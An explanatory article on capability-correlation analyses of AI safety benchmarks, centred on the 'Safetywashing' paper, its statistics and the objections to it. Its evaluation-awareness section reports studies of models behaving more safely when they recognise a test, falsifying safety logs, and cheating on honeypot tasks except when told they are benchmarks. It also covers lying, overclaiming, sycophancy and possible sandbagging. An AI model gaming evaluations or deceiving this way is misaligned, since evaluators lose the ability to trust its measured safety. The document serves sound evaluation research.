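# Objections to capability-correlation analyses of AI safety benchmarks

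## What do capability-correlation analyses compute and conclude?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that turns an AI model's performance into a number. Capability benchmarks test what a model can do, such as solve school mathematics problems or answer medical exam questions. Safety benchmarks test for properties related to harm, such as whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, flatters its users, or contains information that would help someone build a weapon. Developers publish both kinds of score and often present a higher safety score as evidence that a model is safer.

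Capability-correlation analysis checks whether higher scores on a safety benchmark could come from general capability alone. The analyst picks a set of models (the model sample), computes one number for each model's general ability (its capability score), and tests whether models with higher capability scores also score higher on the safety benchmark. If they do, a developer could have obtained a better safety score just by building a more capable model, without any work on safety. Safetywashing means presenting such a gain as safety progress, whether or not on purpose. Differential safety progress, by contrast, is an improvement in safety beyond what capability gains alone would bring.

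The main capability-correlation analysis is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. *Safetywashing* tested dozens of open language models on a long list of safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of them correlated strongly with general capability. The paper has two versions, a preprint first posted in July 2024 and a text in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They differ in the models they test, their numbers and some of their advice.

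### The statistics involved

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. The version used here, Spearman's, runs from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

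The preprint reports each correlation as a percentage, so 0.8 becomes 80%. At that value, the models' capability ranking accounts for 64% of the variance in their benchmark ranks, not 80%, because the share is the square of the correlation.

The first principal component is a weighted sum of scores on several tests, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation among test-takers as possible. If the same pupils in a class tend to do well on all twelve of their exams, this single sum will summarize the class's results fairly well.

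A regression line is the straight line that best predicts one score from another, here safety from capability. A model's residual is its actual safety score minus the score the line predicts, and it serves as a capability-adjusted score. The main results in *Safetywashing* are plain correlations, and later work adds residuals.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

The calculation starts from a table, or matrix, with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. The preprint uses 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and several tests of common-sense reasoning. The sample has 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, which are trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The preprint analyses the two classes separately because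 the further training may change how safety and capability correlate.

Ren and colleagues then standardise each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the rest. Next they compute the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which gives a square matrix C. They use ranks because the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is sensitive to outliers. The weights are the entries of the vector v that satisfies Cv = λv for the largest possible λ. If A is the standardised table, Av gives the capability scores.

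Dividing λ by the number of benchmarks gives the share of the variance in ranks that the component explains. In the preprint, this share is 78.3% for base models and 70.8% for chat models, so a single number for general ability captures most of that variance. The scores are relative and are meaningful only within the sample of models analyzed. Among the chat models, they range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

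A commenter on the authors' forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, asked why they didn't simply average the benchmarks. The authors replied that the component is a more principled choice because it gives more weight to benchmarks that better separate strong models from weak ones, but that a plain average would probably produce very similar results. The choice therefore seems to matter little to the argument.

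The last step is to run the same models on a safety benchmark and compute the capability correlation, which is the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. Every safety score is oriented so that higher means safer, so accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge is inverted. A positive correlation therefore always means that more capable models look safer.

Ren and colleagues also report a compute correlation, which uses training compute in place of the capability score. They estimate compute as six arithmetic operations per model parameter per token of training text. The compute correlation addresses the possible objection that the capability score is made of benchmark results and so might share their quirks. But it is not much of an independent check, because they report a correlation of 0.96 between the capability score and the logarithm of compute in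 both model classes, and two measures that order the models so similarly are bound to give similar answers.

### The main figures and how to read them

The preprint has results for several dozen benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. These are some of the figures for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
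| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation; used as a measure of alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs (English) | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that come in a disguise | −31.4% |
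| Sycophancy | Not adapting answers to please the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A benchmark's correlation with compute is similar to its correlation with capabilities when the latter is strong. The compute correlations are 91.6% for QuALITY, 81.6% for ETHICS, 83.1% for TruthfulQA and −91.1% for the biosecurity part of WMDP. The two measures can differ when the capabilities correlation is weak. CrowS-Pairs has a capabilities correlation of 28.5% but a compute correlation of 2.8%, and the corresponding figures for the human-written jailbreaks are −31.4% and −15.2%.

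The paper offers two comparisons for judging whether a correlation is high. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the American college-entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and most people would say they test the same thing. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. This second figure nearly restates the explained variance, because twelve tests that all correlated with one another at 0.675 would have a first component explaining (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70%, of the variance. The SAT comparison is looser, since a correlation also depends on how widely the test-takers differ in ability.

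The preprint's appendix provides a third comparison. Among chat models, MMLU has an 83.2% correlation with the capability score, and it is one of the twelve benchmarks used to compute that score. ETHICS has an 82.2% correlation even though it isn't one of the twelve. By this measure, a test of moral understanding correlates with general ability about as closely as a standard test of general ability does.

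The preprint classifies correlations below 40% as low. That threshold is sensible for 26 models, because a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.39 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, assuming the models are independent of one another. But "low" includes both weak correlations, such as the one for CrowS-Pairs, and fairly strong negative ones, such as the one for sycophancy, where the more capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The WMDP correlation is strongly negative almost by construction, since the benchmark is a knowledge test with the sign of its score reversed.

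The authors tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of propensity (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do) often do not. They also warn against trusting this or any other intuitive distinction without measuring. For example, ANLI and jailbreak tests seem to measure similar kinds of resistance to adversarial inputs. But ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to trip up older models, has a capability correlation of 81.5%, while jailbreak tests have negative correlations.

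The size of a correlation also depends on which kind of capability is measured. In the proceedings version, Ren and colleagues recompute the correlations with separate scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. TruthfulQA correlates at 61.1% with the mathematics score and 86.0% with the knowledge score. For the biosecurity part of WMDP, the figures are −68.9% and −95.0%. The sign of the correlation is the same across all three scores for nearly all the benchmarks they list.

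### The argument

The correlations are only the first step of an argument. Laid out in full, the preprint's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Across a sample of models, scores on a certain safety benchmark rise closely with capability scores.
2. So the benchmark largely measures general capability.
3. So anyone who makes a model more capable will also raise its score on the benchmark, and can report the gain as safety progress although nobody has made any progress specific to safety.
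4. Benchmarks steer what researchers work on and what developers boast about, and the aim of safety research should be differential safety progress.
5. So researchers should prefer safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability, and developers should not cite strongly correlated ones as evidence of safety.

Only the first of these is a measurement. The second is inferred from it using the idea of the jangle fallacy, a term from psychology for the mistake of believing that two things differ because they have different names. If a "truthfulness" test and a knowledge test put models in almost the same order, they may be measuring the same thing under two labels. This reasoning infers what a test measures from how a particular set of models performed on it, and much of the later dispute concerns that inference.

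For the third step, the preprint describes three ways safetywashing comes about: work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers gets labeled "safety" by association, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. It also gives the example of BBQ, a test of social bias with an ambiguous part, where the text does not settle the answer, and a disambiguated part, where it does. The disambiguated part is close to plain reading comprehension and correlates with capability at 76.8%. BBQ's creators offered it as a comparison for the ambiguous part, but according to the preprint, Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric for its Gemma models. The preprint concludes that advice about how to use a benchmark properly does little to prevent misuse.

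The third step does not strictly need the second. If a benchmark measured a real safety property that happened to improve with capability, a developer could still take credit for a gain that no safety work had produced. But the model would really be safer in that respect, so it would be harder to argue that the progress was false.

A high correlation with capability does not by itself show that a benchmark is open to safetywashing. A rank correlation depends only on order, so five models with scores of 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 could correlate perfectly with capability, even though the differences are too small for anyone to advertise. The preprint acknowledges that a benchmark with a high correlation and a low "slope" is not necessarily open to safetywashing. When a commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* asked what this meant, one of the authors agreed that the variance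 of the benchmark score across models would be a more natural way to put it. A correlation therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how much the scores vary.

The preprint ends with three recommendations. New safety evaluations should report their capability correlation. Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that are not strongly correlated with capability. Developers should not claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress.

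### What the authors do not claim

Capability-correlation analyses conclude that some safety properties are independent of capability and others are not ("Some are, some aren't," as *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* puts it). They do not conclude that more capable models are safer overall. Capability may improve truthfulness while also increasing the knowledge available to someone who wants to build a weapon.

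A low capability correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues note that it may point to flaws in the dataset, such as too little data to detect small changes, or to a benchmark that measures something else entirely. Random scores, for example, would have a capability correlation near zero.

They accept that a strongly correlated benchmark can be worth running, for instance to track dangerous abilities as they emerge. In the forum post they separate "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether models have reached a threshold of ability, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers try to raise scores. They aim their criticism at the second kind.

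Finally, the authors don't claim that the correlations are causal or permanent. In the discussion under the post, one of them agreed that a correlation depends on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, and said that it need not persist for more capable models or models with new safety training. The post gives the example of TruthfulQA, which seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than it later became. The authors thought it reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy. They call the correlations a starting point for finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow, a much more modest claim than the one in the paper's title.

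### Where the two versions differ

The proceedings version uses 14 capability benchmarks, 24 base models and 22 chat models. The component explains 72% of the variance for base models and 71% for chat models. Most results that appear in both versions change little. For chat models, the correlation changes from 82.2% to 0.80 for ETHICS, from 81.2% to 0.83 for TruthfulQA and from −66.8% to −0.73 for sycophancy.

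One of the more important differences between the preprint and the proceedings version is how they classify GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The preprint treats it as a safety benchmark, because researchers have used it to study the supervision of advanced AI, and reports its 77.7% correlation with the capability score as a finding. The proceedings version uses GPQA as one of the capability benchmarks from which that score is calculated. The same team classified GPQA both ways in the same year, so the line between safety and capability benchmarks is partly a matter of choice.

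The other is MACHIAVELLI, which scores models on power-seeking and unethical conduct in text adventure games. The preprint's correlations for chat models are −46.1% for power, −49.9% for utility and about −53% for violations. In the proceedings version they are +0.46, +0.48 and +0.55, and Ren and colleagues conclude that power-seeking decreases with scale. The magnitudes are close but every sign is reversed, which suggests that the direction of scoring changed, more than how the models behaved. Both versions describe the score as negated, so readers cannot easily tell which sign is right and should not rely heavily on either.

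The argument's emphasis also changes. The preprint's abstract warns that correlated benchmarks may enable safetywashing. The proceedings abstract omits the word, and the discussion in that version is mainly about where researchers should direct their effort. It draws on the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's 2019 essay on how methods that exploit growing computing power overtake methods tuned to a fixed amount of it. On this view, if scores on a benchmark improve with capability, larger models will probably solve it, so researchers should turn to problems that scale will not solve. Ren and colleagues now call a strong correlation "a good outcome" for a meaningful safety metric. They recommend working on benchmarks with low correlations and developing safety methods that raise the correlation.

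The warning about safetywashing and the advice about effort appear in both versions, but the warning depends on what a benchmark measures, while the advice depends on whether a pattern among existing models will hold for future ones. The advice could be sound even if every benchmark measured exactly what it is named for.

### The age of the figures, and later uses

These results all come from open-weight models from 2024 or earlier, in families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon, so none of the correlations describes a current frontier system. The main analysis excluded closed models for technical reasons. GPT-4o's capability score, computed separately, was clearly higher than those of the models in the sample.

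*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to newer models, using the correlation with training compute to show that its honesty test does not simply measure knowledge. The benchmark asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to state something else, and counts a contradiction as a lie. Across 27 models, the accuracy of the beliefs correlated with training compute at 87.3% and honesty at −59.9%. Because both scores come from the same set of propositions, the contrast is hard to attribute to subject matter.

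*PropensityBench* (2025) tests models' inclination towards dangerous conduct in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. The reported correlation between general capability and safety on this benchmark is only about 0.10. This Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so it is not exactly comparable with the figures from 2024.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) went further and controlled for capability. They ranked up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on a safety benchmark, an outside measure of behaviour, and a composite of two knowledge tests. They then regressed each of the first two rankings on the third and correlated the residuals. This correlation measures the agreement between benchmark and behaviour that the knowledge tests don't account for. The largest was +0.72 (interval +0.17 to +0.97), across 19 models, between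 AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test.

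## Does a safety score that rises with capability show false progress?

The central objection to treating a high capability correlation as a warning sign is that some kinds of safety should improve as models become more capable. Suppose an AI agent is clearing disk space on a company's server and one of the folders holds the only backup. The agent has to notice this before it can decide to leave the folder alone. A stronger model will notice more often than a weak one, so it will destroy fewer backups even if both are equally inclined to avoid damage. Scores on a benchmark made of such situations would correlate highly with capability, and the improvement in safety would be real.

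Ren and colleagues accept early in their preprint that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they add that the same systems could do more harm if someone used them maliciously. The remaining dispute is whether, and in what sense, a safety gain that comes with capability is false progress.

### Three meanings of "false progress"

A critic who calls a rising safety score false progress may mean that the model got better at the test while its behavior elsewhere stayed the same. Or the critic may mean that the property being tested improved, but because the developer built a larger model and not because anyone worked on safety. A third possibility is that the property improved but the total risk from the model did not fall, because something else got worse.

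In their preprint, Ren and colleagues write that labs can advance alignment benchmarks without advancing safety, that safety research should improve models beyond the standard course of development, and that some capability research raises safety scores without reducing overall risk. A capability correlation supports these three claims to very different degrees.

Showing that a safety property did not improve requires measuring it another way, such as by comparing benchmark scores with models' behavior in real use. A high correlation with capability is not enough, because it would appear both for a mislabeled knowledge test and for an excellent test of a property that depends on knowledge.

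The correlation is more useful for challenging a claim that safety work produced the gain. If models of a certain capability usually score about 70% on a benchmark, a new model of that capability that scores 70% is doing no better than expected. But estimating that expected score requires a regression line, not just the correlation coefficient. Safety training that increased alongside capability may also explain part of the sampled models' scores.

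One benchmark's correlation with capability has almost no bearing on total risk. To estimate total risk, an analyst would have to weigh the gain on that benchmark against losses elsewhere, in a common unit, and account for how widely people use the model. The negative correlations for weapons knowledge are relevant to total risk, but they would be just as relevant if the correlation for truthfulness were zero.

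### When both tests measure the same thing

Capability can raise a safety score in three ways. The safety test may measure the same thing as the capability test, the safety property may require capability, or more capable models may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

AdvGLUE and GLUE are a good example of two tests that measure the same thing. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and AdvGLUE adds typos, replaced words and distracting sentences to its questions to see whether a model still answers correctly. Ren and colleagues report a capability correlation of 65.5% for AdvGLUE and 61.7% for the GLUE tasks it started from. The added changes are the only part of AdvGLUE related to safety, and they did not lower the correlation. Ren and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AdvGLUE++, which uses stronger attacks, but the case is weaker there because its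 correlation is 45.8%.

This comparison is more informative than a correlation alone because the underlying task stays the same and only the safety element changes. An analyst could make the same comparison for any safety benchmark that has an ordinary counterpart.

Tests of human preference are harder to judge. On Chatbot Arena, which has a capability correlation of 62.1%, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. One argument the preprint lists against alignment research is that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them amounts to making it smarter. That seems right about the votes, since a vote for the more competent reply doesn't show whether it was also the safer one. A developer who presents a rise in the rankings as a safety gain therefore has little evidence for it. But this conclusion comes from how people vote, and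 it would hold even if the correlation were lower.

### When capability is an ingredient of safety

Truthfulness depends on knowledge. The preprint distinguishes a truthful statement, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches what the speaker believes. A model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it honestly and still be wrong. To give a true answer, a model needs a correct belief and a tendency to state it, and more capable models have more correct beliefs.

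Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, hint that a model's score depends on both its knowledge and its inclination to answer properly. Ren and colleagues considered the objection that base models may repeat falsehoods from their training text and so show a low correlation between capability and score. They found a correlation of 69.7% for base models, lower than the 81.2% for chat models but still high. The fitted line was also steeper for chat models, with a slope of 38.2 against 30.8. One possible explanation is that further training makes a model more inclined to answer properly, so each gain in knowledge shows up more fully in the score. The comparison is rough because the capability scores of the two classes come from separate calculations.

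Greater capability may also bring real progress in overseeing other models, since a model that checks a second model's code for hidden sabotage has to understand the code. This is the hope behind scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. However, the datasets behind the published correlations, GPQA and QuALITY, measure only whether a single model answers hard questions correctly.

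Oversight experiments usually measure how much a weaker judge gains from a stronger adviser. Suppose the judge scores 55% alone and 70% with advice from a model that would score 85% by itself. The advice has closed half of the gap. An adviser that would score 95% might close more of it, or less if its mistakes were harder to spot. So the 88.8% correlation for QuALITY concerns a model's own accuracy, which is only one ingredient of good oversight. Ren and colleagues also describe many methods developed on such datasets as repackaged capability work. That may be a fair description of the methods, but a competent overseer could still be safer than an incompetent one. However, the model under supervision grows more capable too, and its faults may become subtler at the same rate.

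Hazards such as sycophancy show most clearly that greater capability does not ensure good behaviour. As models become more capable, they get better at recognising moral considerations, which the ETHICS benchmark tests, but they also become more sycophantic. The preprint mentions a related distinction between cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, and compassionate empathy, which adds a wish to help. It also quotes a remark that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without acting morally.

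The preprint also describes a much bolder claim, which it calls dubious, that smarter AIs will be more moral. The argument is that more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, and that cooperation helps with almost any goal. A related argument holds that models will lose their biases automatically, because a model that understands racism better can follow an instruction to avoid it. The correlations count against both arguments, since sycophancy worsened with capability and the main bias benchmarks were only weakly linked to it. The objection at the start of this section claims only that an ingredient of some safety properties improves with capability.

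### Recognition times willingness

A small calculation makes the objection precise. Let safe conduct be the chance that a model acts safely in a hazardous situation, and suppose that it equals the chance of recognising the hazard times the chance of acting on it once recognised:

safe conduct = recognition × willingness

In this example, a model avoids a hazard only if it recognises the hazard and is willing to act on it, never by luck. If it recognises hazards with probability 0.5 and is willing to act on those it recognises with probability 0.8, it acts safely with probability 0.40. A more capable model that recognises hazards with probability 0.9 and is equally willing acts safely with probability 0.72, so the number of failures in a thousand hazardous situations falls from 600 to 280. This gain is real and benefits anyone who depends on the model, but it is not differential safety progress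 because all of it came from capability.

If recognition stays at 0.5 and safety training raises willingness from 0.8 to 1.0, safe conduct rises from 0.40 to only 0.50. All of this gain is differential progress, but it is less than a third of the earlier gain. Work on willingness cannot achieve more at this level of recognition, because a model cannot act on a hazard it has missed.

If both changes happen together, safe conduct rises by 0.50, from 0.40 to 0.90. Better recognition alone would raise it by 0.32, and greater willingness alone by 0.10. The remaining 0.08 appears only when both improve, so neither the capability team nor the safety team can take sole credit for it.

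The 0.32 gain is also less clearly due to capability alone than it seems. If willingness had been 0.2, the same improvement in recognition would have raised safe conduct only from 0.10 to 0.18. So if earlier safety training produced the willingness of 0.8, most of the gain depends on that training. The claim that safe conduct improved, but not through safety work, would then be true only of the latest step.

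A capability correlation cannot separate these cases. Here are five models in order of capability, first with constant willingness and then with willingness that falls as capability grows:

| Recognition | Safe conduct if willingness stays at 0.8 | Falling willingness | Safe conduct if willingness falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
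| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Safe conduct rises in step with capability in both samples, so the capability correlation is exactly 1 in each. In the second sample, the most capable model ignores 40% of the hazards it recognises, compared with 20% for the least capable. The most capable model is still safer overall, at least while recognition keeps improving. But recognition cannot rise above 1, and willingness could keep falling. The preprint's list of arguments for alignment research includes a similar worry, that capabilities may carry over to unfamiliar situations better than good goals do.

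The objection therefore refutes the claim that a score correlated with capability shows no improvement, but it doesn't make such a score reassuring. A benchmark that measured recognition and willingness separately would be much more informative than one that reported only their product.

### When more capable models recognise tests

The last and most troubling way capability can raise a safety score is by helping models recognise tests. Suppose five models each recognise a hazard with probability 0.7 and, in real use, act on a recognised hazard with probability 0.8, so each behaves safely with probability 0.56. When they recognise that they are being tested, they act on every hazard they recognise. If the weakest model recognises 10% of tests and the strongest 90%, their benchmark scores will range from 0.57 to 0.69. The scores can again correlate perfectly with capability, even though no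 model is safer in use than the others.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It can explain a correlation between safety scores and capability only if it grows with capability and makes models behave more safely in tests. There is better evidence that it grows with capability than that it makes models behave more safely in tests.

Among open models, size is an unreliable guide to evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes did this better in larger models, following a power law. The researchers left out the Qwen models, citing unusual patterns and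 possible contamination, and their appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the trend.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) added Qwen back and tested more sizes within each family. It used probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, and scored them by AUROC. This is the chance that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, then dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and recovered to 0.730 at 32 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell with size, from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586. These results are hard to reconcile with a general scaling law. However, a probe shows only what an outsider can extract from the activations, and the model may not use that information.

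*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of open models, asked 37 of them to classify conversations as tests or real use. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819, and models of 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to guessing. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, whereas instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Some of the apparent skill was sensitivity to format. When the researchers put real requests into benchmark format and test questions into casual language, the best score fell to 0.622 and several models that had done well dropped to chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) likewise found that smaller models rely on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation.

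The trend is clearer among frontier models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts and used the best set of questions for each model. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each closed family, the newest model scored highest, at 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.87 for Google and 0.83 for OpenAI. These scores measure how well a model can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The paper does not address whether models think about tests unprompted.

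Other 2026 reports cover models that recognize tests without being prompted. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes work by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. The models' evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models, and the laboratory linked the change to a broader leap in capability. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs inside its models that test awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

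The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from OpenAI. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed one model, o3, through a phase of capability-only training that came before any safety training and included no alignment tasks. During this phase, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Newer and larger models differ from older and smaller ones in many ways, but here capability training is the only candidate cause of the increase.

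The effect of recognition on behaviour is much less settled. In the same study, the rate of misaligned actions in the alignment tests mostly held steady or rose, even as the model reasoned more about oversight. But in one environment, which tempts the model to falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% by release, and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

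Nayan and colleagues varied what 35 models were told about the situation. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models behaved well mainly to impress graders, they should have complied less when told about a grader than when told that the situation was real.

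In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models behaving less safely in tests than in comparable production use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. These results suggest that a more capable model may score better only because it guesses a test's purpose more accurately, though researchers have yet to test this across models.

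The most worrying result, though also one of the most tentative, comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested models in a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut that exists only to catch cheating. When the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a wider set of such tasks. But it still cheated in an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as often as the earlier Opus 5.5. If these findings hold up, Fable 5.2 scores better without behaving better, which is false progress. However, they come from a couple of days' work, and the benchmark comparison tested only one added line in one environment.

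Test recognition is a poor explanation for the correlations of 2024. The models in that sample were open and often small, and such models recognise tests badly. The pattern across benchmarks also doesn't fit this explanation. Recognising a test does not supply the answer to a TruthfulQA question, but it could easily help a model refuse a jailbreak or avoid flattery, and on those benchmarks more capable models did no better or did worse. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that models may deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which would look like safety on the inverted WMDP scale. But the more capable models in the 2024 sample showed more weapons knowledge, so there is no sign that they hid it.

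This explanation remains plausible for current frontier models, particularly on tests of propensity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it might be in a test. Neither a capability correlation nor subtracting capability from the score can establish whether the explanation is correct. Evidence from outside the test can help, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment, as well as simulated deployment, alongside fixed tests.

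### How the authors reply

Ren and colleagues mainly reply that they care about differential progress. They compare AI with ordinary computing, where people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as safety and capability are in AI, a company could present a speed increase as security research.

This is a good answer to a developer who wants credit for safety work, but a poor answer to whether the model became safer, because it implies that the model did. In the worked example, a hospital choosing between two models should prefer the one with a safe conduct of 0.72, whatever produced the difference. A funder deciding whether a safety team has earned another grant should care a great deal about what produced it. The dispute is partly between people asking whether the model is safer and people asking whether safety work made it so.

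Ren and colleagues also reply that hazards grow with capability. The WMDP correlations for chemical weapons and cyberattacks, −81.1% and −86.0%, are nearly as strong as the one for biology.

The reply is correct. When safe conduct rises from 0.40 to 0.72, the failure rate falls from 0.60 to 0.28. If people then use the model in more than about 2.1 times as many hazardous situations, the total number of failures rises. Total harm can also rise if each failure becomes that much more serious. But this is an objection about total risk, and the rate of safe conduct has still improved. Total risk could also rise after a gain that came entirely from safety research, if the safer model attracted more users.

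*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* describes its ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Adam Khoja, one of its authors, repeats this in the comments and hopes for training recipes that would tie all of them. The preprint says that researchers should judge a new safety technique partly by how far it links safety scores to scale. Once the link exists, they can turn to other work.

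This fits awkwardly with the advice to distrust strongly correlated benchmarks. Take five models whose willingness has nothing much to do with capability, and suppose that somebody invents a method that makes every model act on every hazard it recognises:

| Recognition | Willingness before | Safe conduct before | Safe conduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
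| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Every model becomes safer, and the average safety score rises from 0.43 to 0.70. The capability correlation rises from 0.30, which is low by the preprint's standard, to 1. The benchmark's questions are the same and measure what they did before. Yet a reader who knew only the new correlation would mistake this safety improvement for safetywashing, concluding that the benchmark mostly measures capability and that developers should stop citing it.

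The preprint's advice about credit is consistent if a correlation describes a benchmark together with a particular set of models at a particular time. When a safety method is new, its inventors can show differential progress by comparing models with and without it at equal capability. After everyone has adopted it, further gains will come from capability, and nobody should claim them as new safety work. The preprint leaves room for this reading when it says that researchers should regularly reassess how closely benchmarks are tied to capability as training methods change. But on this reading, a high correlation is not enough to conclude that a benchmark merely measures capability, because the preprint's own ideal would produce high correlations on good benchmarks.

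A strong correlation with capability also may not be the best outcome. A method that helped weak models recognise hazards, such as giving them a checklist, would weaken the correlation while making the weakest models much safer. High safety in every model seems a better aim than a high correlation, and the two coincide only when further scaling provides the remaining improvement in safety.

### Slope and spread

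Whether a developer can mislead anyone with a benchmark depends on how many points capability adds to the score. This was the point behind the question about "slope" that the commenter nostalgebraist asked under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. For a Pearson correlation, a simple formula connects the two:

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores ÷ spread of capability scores)

The standard deviation of capability scores is the same for all benchmarks tested on the same models, so once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how much the safety scores vary. nostalgebraist suggested reporting that variation directly, or reporting only the slope, since a metric is useful for safetywashing precisely when it rises a lot as capability rises.

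Suppose one benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 and a spread of 1 percentage point. A model that is one standard deviation more capable can expect to gain 0.9 points, which is too little to publicize. A second benchmark has a correlation of 0.35, which the preprint's 40% threshold would class as low, and a spread of 15 points. The expected gain there is 5.25 points, almost six times as much. These figures are only approximate for the published results, which use ranks, but a benchmark with a higher correlation can clearly offer less scope for misreporting.

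Khoja, a co-author, agreed that variance is the more natural measure. He wrote that the team had not thought very closely about whether slopes would be better, and had chosen correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks. He also explained why low variance should help. If scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a targeted safety method will probably change them much more than capability does, and the change will be easy to see.

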